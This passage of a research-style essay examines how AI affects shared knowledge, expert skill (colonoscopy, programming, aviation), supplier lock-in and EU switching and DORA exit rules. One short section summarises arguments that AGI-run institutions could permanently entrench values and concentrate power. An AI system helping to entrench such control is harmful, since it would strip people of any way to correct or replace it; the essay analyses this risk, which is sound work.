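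AI probably explains much of the later fall. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues as strong evidence that programmers were taking their questions to AI instead. They also cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The Wikipedia finding is especially informative because a general loss of interest in the site would have affected other subjects just as much.

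The fall in questions may still overstate the loss of knowledge. The number of questions doesn't include people who read the archive, and Stack Overflow says it is a poor measure. The public record loses nothing when beginners ask a chatbot how to sort a list instead of posting the question again, but if an engineer fixes a new fault with a chatbot's help and never publishes the solution, other people have to work it out again.

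Knowledge at Wharton suggests that sites like Stack Overflow may become smaller and more specialised as routine questions move to AI. But Sharma, a researcher it quotes, points out that routine questions generate the traffic. Without them, there may be too few visitors to answer the difficult ones. Some of the missing knowledge may survive in AI companies' records of conversations. If a company used those records to improve its model, programmers could still get good answers, but only through that company.

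*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) derives a demanding test from the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. If AI depends on a public record and causes it to shrink, its advice should eventually get worse in the fields where the record has shrunk most. Programming is an obvious test case, and coding models have kept improving while public programming questions disappeared. The damage could still come later, but for now this counts against the theory. Programming may be unusually safe because developers can train models on code that a computer has run and checked. Fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive would be a better test.

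### Similar code, different methods

People who get similar suggestions from AI can still produce different work, since they can choose which suggestions to accept. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied this using 61,565 public entries to 285 machine-learning contests on the site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so their solutions are easier to compare than essays on different subjects.

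Many of the entries include a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random calculations repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9 percent by May 2026.

Burtch then compared entries in two ways, by the literal text of the code and by its apparent purpose and method. After ChatGPT's release, entries to the same contest became more alike in their text, but the similarity of their methods didn't change significantly. The convergence was strongest in routine details such as variable names and plotting commands, and didn't extend to the commands that run machine-learning algorithms. Burtch found the same pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of newcomers can't explain it.

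Burtch's explanation is that people tell the AI which method to use and leave it to fill in the rest. If so, the amount of narrowing depends on how much people delegate. Someone who asks only for a working solution also lets the AI choose the method.

The evidence on methods isn't conclusive. The margin of error for the average difference between entries is wide enough that methods may have converged as quickly as text. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions the entries cover, rules out a similar decline. But on the first measure, methods were slightly more similar in contests with more signs of AI use, an effect about half as large as the one for text. Kaggle also rewards people for beating everyone else, so they have more reason to try something different than an office worker who just needs to write an acceptable report.

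### What people know

There is good evidence that AI answers are less varied than the web, but much less evidence about how AI affects what people know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model changed people's own views. Burtch cites a more reassuring experiment, in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas. Neither experiment shows whether rare knowledge disappears from a whole community over time.

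A community could lose knowledge even while each of its members gained some. Suppose 100 gardeners each know two ways of dealing with slugs, and between them they know 20. They all start asking the same chatbot, which teaches them the same five methods, and they forget the others. Each gardener now knows more, but the group knows five methods instead of 20. Researchers who tested the gardeners individually would record an improvement. To detect the loss, they would have to count the distinct methods known across the whole group before and after, and compare the change with that in a group that had kept using books and search engines.

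## Human expertise as a reserve

If an AI system that reads scans makes mistakes or goes offline, a hospital may expect its radiologists to catch the errors or take over the work. They can act as a reserve in this way only under three conditions:

1. Their skill survives while the AI does most of the work.
2. Enough people have the skill.
3. They form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

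A hospital can lose skill, staff numbers or independent judgement while everyone keeps the same job title. A radiologist who has spent five years approving AI reports may have become slow and unsure when reading scans alone. A department that used to have 20 radiologists may have kept only two, who still read scans well but can't read 400 a day. A radiologist who always opens the AI's report first may seldom notice what it missed. Having enough radiologists matters most in an outage, when every case needs a person at once. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's report matters only for catching errors, since in an outage there is no AI answer to influence anyone.

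*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an existing skill through leaving the task to AI. In principle, a person can recover the skill by practising again, but someone who relied on AI from the beginning may have no skill to recover.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

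*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI was active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

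The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had without AI in the first. They may have lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

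*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. This objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by 20 percent, about the same proportion as the main measure, but with too much uncertainty to count as significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

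A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

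| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have been less alert when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't find more polyps with AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The trial can't rule out a substantial loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Together, the studies fit a temporary drop in alertness at least as well as a lasting loss of skill.

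### Learning with an assistant

Beginners may have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none had used before. Half could ask a chatbot that was able to write the full solution, but they weren't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

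Four programmers who left all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test what people remembered later. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* adds that the programmers used a chat assistant, and that the researchers expect coding agents to have a stronger effect.

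Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller gap in an experiment that took about 15 minutes. They analysed results from 585 people solving fraction problems, about half of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar. When the AI disappeared without warning, its users solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the cause was probably missed practice or irritation at losing the help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the general point that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

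Some experiments found that using AI improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The AI group then did better on tests without it and kept most of the gain a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the initial gain as 0.27 standard deviations. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a similar benefit among law students at the University of Minnesota.

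Existing expertise may affect who benefits from AI. David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then set a task without it. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that only the senior lawyers in the AI group beat the control group, by 0.45 standard deviations according to the newsletter The Signal. Juniors in the AI group did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly.

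The design of the assistant also matters, and the evidence for this is stronger because researchers assigned the designs at random. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao also describes, ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school students' marks on maths practice by 48 percent but lowered their marks by 17 percent in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on how they use an assistant made them hand over less of their thinking to it. The paper leaves open the harder challenge of getting people to do better afterwards than if they had never had AI.

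### Skill that nobody has checked

An employer can't tell from finished work whether the person who did it has learned anything. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants ChatGPT and some training for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better than a control group, but showed no sign of knowing more once they no longer had the tool. A firm that counted them as data scientists could not rely on them as a reserve if it lost access to the AI.

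*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites an experiment with 69 students, researchers and developers in which AI more than doubled how much of a task the typical participant completed. But their typical score on questions about the code they had just produced fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. That is still a high score, but the part they misunderstood could contain an important error.

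Testing people without AI is the obvious way to find out. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, users whose records looked more like AI-assisted practice generally improved a little more slowly. Those who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear sign of this slowdown. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so select people who use it to practise rather than to avoid practising. However, Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt, which could also indicate a good programmer.

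### Judging before the machine does

A person can be worse than an AI at a task and still be a useful check on it. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each classify 100 scans as healthy or diseased. The AI gets 2 wrong, the radiologist gets 10 wrong, and their errors are independent. If the radiologist judges every scan before seeing the AI's answer and a colleague reviews the disagreements, the colleague will review about 12 scans, including an average of 1.8 of the AI's 2 errors. Letting the radiologist overrule the AI instead would be a mistake, because the hospital would be back to 10 errors. If an equally skilled radiologist sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the review will include an average of only 0.9 of the AI's errors.

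Experiments suggest that people do follow AI advice. Yao cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, also cited by Yao, AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

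One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 in a task about choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. With these designs, people accepted less wrong advice than when the AI showed its answer and an explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. They also liked the designs less, which could be a problem in a busy clinic where staff can click through a form without thinking.

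### How pilots stay in practice

In the late 1990s Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, warned about "children of the magenta line", pilots who depended on following the coloured route on their navigation screens. The danger became clear in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) applies Vanderburgh's warning to office workers who never learn to do their jobs without AI.

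American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator. Their simulator training includes flying a departure and an arrival by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. The number of accidents these measures prevent is hard to estimate because accidents are rare and aircraft have improved as well.

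Practice has to cover the skills most likely to fade. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A hospital that copied the airlines should therefore have doctors find and interpret abnormalities without AI. Checking only that they can still handle the camera might miss a decline in these skills.

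### Where the next experts come from

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. Fewer people may therefore have the judgement to replace the experts who retire.

A shortage of experts could take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year, 40 retire and 40 trainees qualify after ten years of training. If employers stop hiring beginners today, the profession will still have 1,000 experts in ten years, because the existing trainees will keep qualifying. The number will then fall by 40 a year. If employers start hiring again as soon as they are 100 experts short, the first new experts will qualify ten years later, when only 500 are left.

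Young workers' jobs show some early signs of this. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. A general slump in youth hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the exposed occupations include much of the technology industry, which may have had other reasons to cut back.

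Enrolment in computing courses at American universities also fell in 2026. Fear of competition from AI may have put students off, but they may have had other reasons.

The argument also assumes that people need routine work to become experts. Autor (2026) treats this as an open question in *LAIbor Economics*, asking whether people can gain judgement without "the sweat equity of grunt work". Evidence from chess is encouraging: Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. But the computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to work out their own moves. Robotic surgery is less encouraging, as Beane found that when an expert surgeon controlled the robot from a console, there was less need for trainees to take part, and the approved ways of learning stopped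 working.

An employer that trains a beginner may lose them to a rival, so employers have a reason to leave training to others. Governments or professional bodies could fund protected training posts, as many countries already do for junior doctors. Besides paying a salary, the posts would need to reserve suitable work for trainees, because a trainee who spends all day approving AI output may learn little. There is little direct evidence yet on how well such posts would work in jobs that AI has changed.

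### Skills that can safely lapse

People have stopped practising many skills without much harm. Schooling points out that few of us remember phone numbers any more, and that a phone's contact list rarely fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares the small body of evidence for AI deskilling with a much larger record from earlier technologies, most of which is evidence against deskilling.

Neely (2026) replies in *The skill was in the tool, not the person* that calculators and spreadsheets carried out skills people already had, whereas generative AI performs the skill for them. This distinction is not quite right, since many people use a calculator for divisions they never learned to do by hand. A better reason to treat calculators differently is that they are almost never wrong, cost very little and work without anyone's permission. If one breaks, its owner can use another within minutes.

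A skill can become worth keeping again if its replacement starts to look vulnerable. Around 2015 the US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. It kept GPS for everyday navigation.

### When practice is worth its cost

A reserve is worth paying for if

*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance each year of losing the AI, *q* is the chance that the reserve works when needed, *D* is the damage it would then prevent, and *C* is the yearly cost of practice.

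Suppose a hospital has replaced its clerks with an AI system for sorting referral letters. In this illustration, each day without sorting costs €20,000, and organising people to sort by hand would take 90 days. Twenty former clerks still work elsewhere in the hospital, and each spends four days a year sorting letters without AI. At €250 per clerk per day, this practice costs €20,000 a year. If the practice let them restart sorting within ten days of an AI failure, it would prevent 80 days of losses, or €1.6 million.

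With a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing the AI, a reserve that always works is worth €32,000 a year, which covers the cost of the practice. If the reserve has only an even chance of working, it is worth €16,000 a year, which is less than the practice costs. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the clerks can still do the job, and an unannounced drill with the AI switched off would help it find out.

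Practice can also uncover the AI's mistakes. If the clerks sort 8,000 letters a year before seeing the AI's answers, and the AI misjudges 1 percent of them, it makes 80 errors. If catching an error saves €150, catching half of them would save €6,000. Together with the €16,000, this would justify the cost.

If a backup AI system could take over within a day, losing the main system would cost only €20,000, or €400 a year on average. Outages would then be a poor reason to keep up the skills of 20 clerks. Shared errors might still justify it, because the backup could misjudge the same letters as the main system.

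Keeping people skilled can also increase output when the AI never fails. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers who gain skill through effort and lose it at a steady rate, with AI reducing their effort. Suppose that without AI, skilled workers produce 10 units a day and unskilled workers 4. Each year, 30 percent of unskilled workers become skilled and 10 percent of skilled workers lose their skill, so in the long run three-quarters are skilled and average output is 8.5. With AI, skilled workers produce 11 units and unskilled workers 7, but only 5 percent of unskilled workers become skilled each year. The skilled share falls to a third and average output to 8.3, even though AI makes workers at each skill level more productive. If the AI raised unskilled workers' output to 8, the average would rise to 9, and the employer would have no reason to pay for practice except as protection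 against errors or outages.

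## Lock-in and the rules that keep exit possible

The fourth premise is that diversity and independence keep it possible to leave a system that turns out badly. They are supposed to prevent lock-in, a state that is difficult or impossible to leave even when a better one is available.

Lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a system, is different from fragility, its tendency to fail. A bank may be locked in to the forty-year-old software that runs its accounts because nobody there knows how to replace it, even though the software almost never fails. A travel website may use a free translation service that crashes every week but that it could replace in an afternoon. The worst case is a system that is both fragile and hard to leave, because its users have to wait out every failure.

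### The cost of moving

Switching suppliers pays if

gain per month × months the gain lasts > cost of switching

For example, an insurer that handles claims with one company's model might face these costs if it moved to another.

| Work needed to switch | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing 300 prompts, the written instructions for the model | €60,000 |
| Tuning the new model on the insurer's past claims | €40,000 |
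| Moving the assistant's stored memory of customers and cases | €20,000 |
| Retraining 100 staff for a day | €30,000 |
| Total | €150,000 |

If switching to the rival would save €10,000 a month, the insurer gains only if the saving lasts more than 15 months. AI models often overtake each other. If the insurer expects its present supplier to catch up within six months, switching would save at most €60,000, less than it costs, so the insurer should stay. This could happen repeatedly for years, and the insurer would often be using the worse model even though staying was the right decision each time.

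Switching costs also let a supplier charge more. If an equally good rival appears and the insurer plans two years ahead, its supplier can charge up to €6,250 a month more than the rival before switching would save the insurer money. Competition for new customers doesn't prevent this if the supplier can offer discounts only to them.

The insurer can reduce the cost of switching in advance by keeping its own copies of its prompts, tuning examples and a set of test claims with known answers. If switching then costs €60,000, a saving of €10,000 a month has to last only six months to cover it.

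### When an early lead decides the winner

Some technologies become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track width as the lines they connect to. An AI model might benefit similarly, because more users provide more feedback and developers write more tools for a popular model.

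In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how this can leave everyone with the worse technology. In one of his examples, technology A starts out better but B improves faster with use.

| Earlier users | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because 10 is more than 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second user, while B is still worth only 4. Everyone therefore chooses A, although B would be worth far more once 90 people had used it. In the main version of the model, users have different tastes and arrive in random order, so a chance run of early users who prefer one technology can decide the outcome.

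Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that harmful lock-in is common. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but say the result may be as good as the alternative, or may be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if a better outcome was feasible and someone could have known it. They argue that in such cases someone could usually make money by fixing the mistake.

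In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in total, to make B as attractive to them as an unused A. B would need no subsidy after that. Users 31 to 100 would together get 840 more from B than from an unused A, and the company could recover its 90 by charging them for part of that gain. The owner of A could also offer subsidies, but would have less to gain from winning.

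Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS over Sony's supposedly superior Betamax video format. Sony started selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS, which went on sale there in 1977, was very similar but could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and it outsold Betamax within months. If an early lead were decisive, Betamax should have won.

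The market for AI models has so far looked more like the video market than Arthur's example. Leaders change often, and new developers keep entering. A chipmaker with a large lead in customers, software and experience is much harder to catch than a leading AI developer.

However, the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe relies on one company owning the better technology. The company subsidises early users because it expects to collect from later ones, so it has a reason to make leaving difficult. Liebowitz and Margolis also regard staying with a technology as efficient whenever switching costs more than it gains. That is reasonable in normal times, but the same switching costs would hurt a customer whose supplier suddenly closed its account.

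### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People might also stay with a system because its answers have convinced them that nothing is wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests how this could happen. A model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from their more confident replies. Users treat the model as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own beliefs.

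In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate some quantity. Each keeps making observations of its own, with random errors. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the correct value if

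(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies confidence on each trip around the loop. The AI adds up the confidence of *N* − 1 people, weighted by λ₁, and each person then takes on the AI's confidence, weighted by λ₂. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, confidence is multiplied by about 4 each time, even if nobody has learned anything new. Real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the repeated influence of the first few observations soon outweighs it. With weights of 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.25, so that influence fades and the group eventually finds the correct value.

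This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a belief counts as false even if it's only slightly wrong. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the model's equations imply that the final error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in one person's single observation, because the errors in the group's early observations largely cancel out. The loop would do more harm if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, since the group would then hardly respond to better evidence later.

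Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four contentious claims from an online debating forum, including one about whether population decline would benefit young people. In each round, the authority gave a summary of everyone's opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic.

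The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, even extreme agreement, but the design makes this likely. The same model played every person, the instructions set how far each one should trust the authority, and there was no new evidence. Real people also talk to each other and sometimes check facts.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Each new version of a model had learned from more recent human text, so if people and models were reinforcing each other's beliefs, variety should have started falling faster, or rising more slowly, after each update.

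On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three updates that could be tested. But over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 percent of users, the estimated effect of updates was to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

Something else could have caused these changes. If a new version refused more political questions, for example, people might have stopped asking them without changing their minds. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops, and call for randomised experiments. Their data justify such experiments but don't show that AI has locked in anyone's beliefs.

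Using several models could weaken the loop. Suppose 100 people use one AI and both weights are 0.15, so the multiplier is 2.25. If they divide equally among four AIs that learn only from their own users, each group has 25 people and a multiplier of about 0.56, so the echo fades. This works only if each AI still gives each person the same weight. An AI with a quarter as many users might give each one four times the weight, which would bring the multiplier back to 2.25. Training the AIs on each other's outputs would also reconnect the groups.

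### Values that never change

Some researchers worry about lock-in on a much longer timescale. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task at least as well as people, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions of years or longer.

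Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store an exact description of its goals, make many copies and correct any that became corrupted. The AI systems running it need not age or retire, and it could test new ones for loyalty before giving them any power. If its original values were bad, the people living under it might have no way to replace them.

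The argument is about what would be possible and doesn't establish that anyone would do it. It also depends on people being able to give an AI stable goals, a condition Riedel (2021) states in *Value lock-in notes*.

Whether several independent powers would prevent such lock-in depends partly on the definition. *What is lock-in* describes Riedel's version, in which a single decision-maker controls the world and its values never change. By that definition, a world with several independent powers isn't locked in, though one of them might later overpower the others. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that AGI would radically concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, which would make this easier.

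Several powers could also agree to share control permanently and use AI to enforce the agreement. Or each could lock in its own values within its borders. The world would then contain a variety of values, but a citizen of one of these states might be as trapped as under a single world government. For protection, that citizen would need somewhere else to go and a way to get there, or a way to change the government at home.

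### The right to change cloud supplier

Governments have started to regulate ordinary obstacles to leaving a supplier. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives cloud customers a right to switch to another supplier or to their own machines. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025.

The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), which isn't legally binding, explains the switching procedure. The customer gives up to two months' notice, and the supplier then has up to 30 days to complete its part of the switch. A supplier that can show this is technically impossible can take up to seven months. The customer can also ask for more time. Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge only what the switch costs them, and after that they may not charge for it.

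The law firm Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic for moving simple services but not complex ones. The supplier doesn't have to rebuild the customer's service at the new supplier. Suppliers of basic computing power must help the customer reach similar results after the move, but suppliers of finished software only have to provide open interfaces and data in a usable format.

The EU Data Act doesn't mention AI models as a category. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that it probably covers a model that businesses access through an interface and pay for by the amount of text, because they are in effect renting computing power. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary consumer chatbot, because its users are paying for answers. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that enforces the Act, similarly excludes music and video streaming from its definition of a *data processing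 service*.

Even where the Act applies, Gauci finds no right to a model's weights or training data. The insurer in the earlier example could probably take its prompts, past claims and stored records with it, but it would have to tune another model from scratch. If the supplier's charge for transferring data made up €2,000 of the insurer's €150,000 switching cost, the ban on charges would still leave it to pay the other €148,000, including the cost of testing its prompts and retraining its staff.

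The rules may also become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains that the package would exempt many custom-made services, and services from smaller suppliers, from most of the switching rules if the contract dates from 12 September 2025 or earlier. A June 2026 draft from EU governments would allow reasonable penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Two European Parliament committees want to delete the exemptions because the exemptions could lock customers in for years and suppliers might relabel standard products as custom-made.

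None of these changes to the Data Act is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its own in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It's still unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or only move their data (Greenberg Traurig, *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*).

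All of this helps a customer who decides to leave a supplier that is still running. A right to switch within three months is of little use during an outage, or after a supplier has cut the customer off, unless the customer has a substitute ready.

### Exit plans for banks

Financial regulators have gone further, because one failed supplier could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move to them, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. A rented AI model that decides loan applications would normally fall under this duty, whoever supplies it.

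DORA also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. They choose these suppliers by considering how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's client firms are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators started from the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts. They designated 19 companies in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them.

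Regulators can inspect these companies, demand information and recommend changes, but they can't simply order a cloud company to redesign its service. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over American cloud companies when the list includes only some of their EU subsidiaries.

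OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, as První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026) notes. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that direct supervision could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). For now, when a bank uses a model through Microsoft's cloud, regulators supervise the host but don't directly supervise the company that trained the model.

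Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties". A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must test whether it could withstand severe disruption, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to its services. The law could cover AI companies as well as cloud companies. But at the start of 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, so the rules did not yet apply to any.

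The evidence that banks need protection from supplier failures is stronger than the evidence that exit plans provide it. Outside suppliers caused about a third of technology failures, according to the first annual DORA report, which Walker (2026) describes in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Denis Beau of the French central bank, quoted in První zprávy, puts their share of serious incidents in France at 60 percent. His figure includes indirect links to suppliers, which may explain part of the difference.

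Neither figure shows what happens when a bank tries to leave its supplier. Moving to another supplier can take months under the Data Act, and most outages, including Microsoft's in November 2026, end long before a bank could do so. During a short outage, a bank needs a second system that is already running or staff who can do the work by hand. Exit plans are more useful if a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws permanently, but this is so rare that there is little experience to learn from.

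A bank could test its plan by running a day's real cases through the backup and measuring how long it takes and how many decisions change. But a plan that passes this test may still fail if every bank switches at once. If 30 banks name the same backup AI company and it has spare capacity for only five, 25 would have no service. Regulators can see this problem more easily than any one bank because they receive all the banks' contract registers.

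### When the alternatives are alike

Easy switching protects customers from high prices or closed accounts even if every supplier offers almost the same model. Similar models also make switching easier, because old prompts are more likely to work on the new model. But similarity is a problem when customers want to leave because of a model's errors or bias, since rival language models often give the same wrong answers.

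Suppose the insurer's model rejects 100 valid claims a year, and an equally accurate rival would also reject 100, including 60 of the same ones. If the insurer switches, 40 customers get the money they are owed and 40 others no longer do. The total number of wrongful rejections stays at 100 however much the two models' errors differ, because both models make the same number of errors.

The insurer would do better to use both models and have a person review the 80 valid claims on which they disagree. If the reviewer decides correctly, only the 60 shared errors remain. A rival whose errors overlapped less would leave fewer. The Data Act helps less with this arrangement than with switching. After January 2027, a supplier can't charge departing customers for moving their data, but it can charge customers who use two services in parallel for the cost of transferring data.

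Easier switching could even make users' errors more alike. If all 30 banks can move cheaply to whichever model is currently the most accurate, most of them probably will, and they will then share that model's errors. High switching costs would leave some of them on older or different models. That would be a poor reason to keep the costs high, since the banks would be stuck with worse models and weaker bargaining power. But rules that make exit easier can't be relied on to preserve diversity.

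## Loss of access and the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

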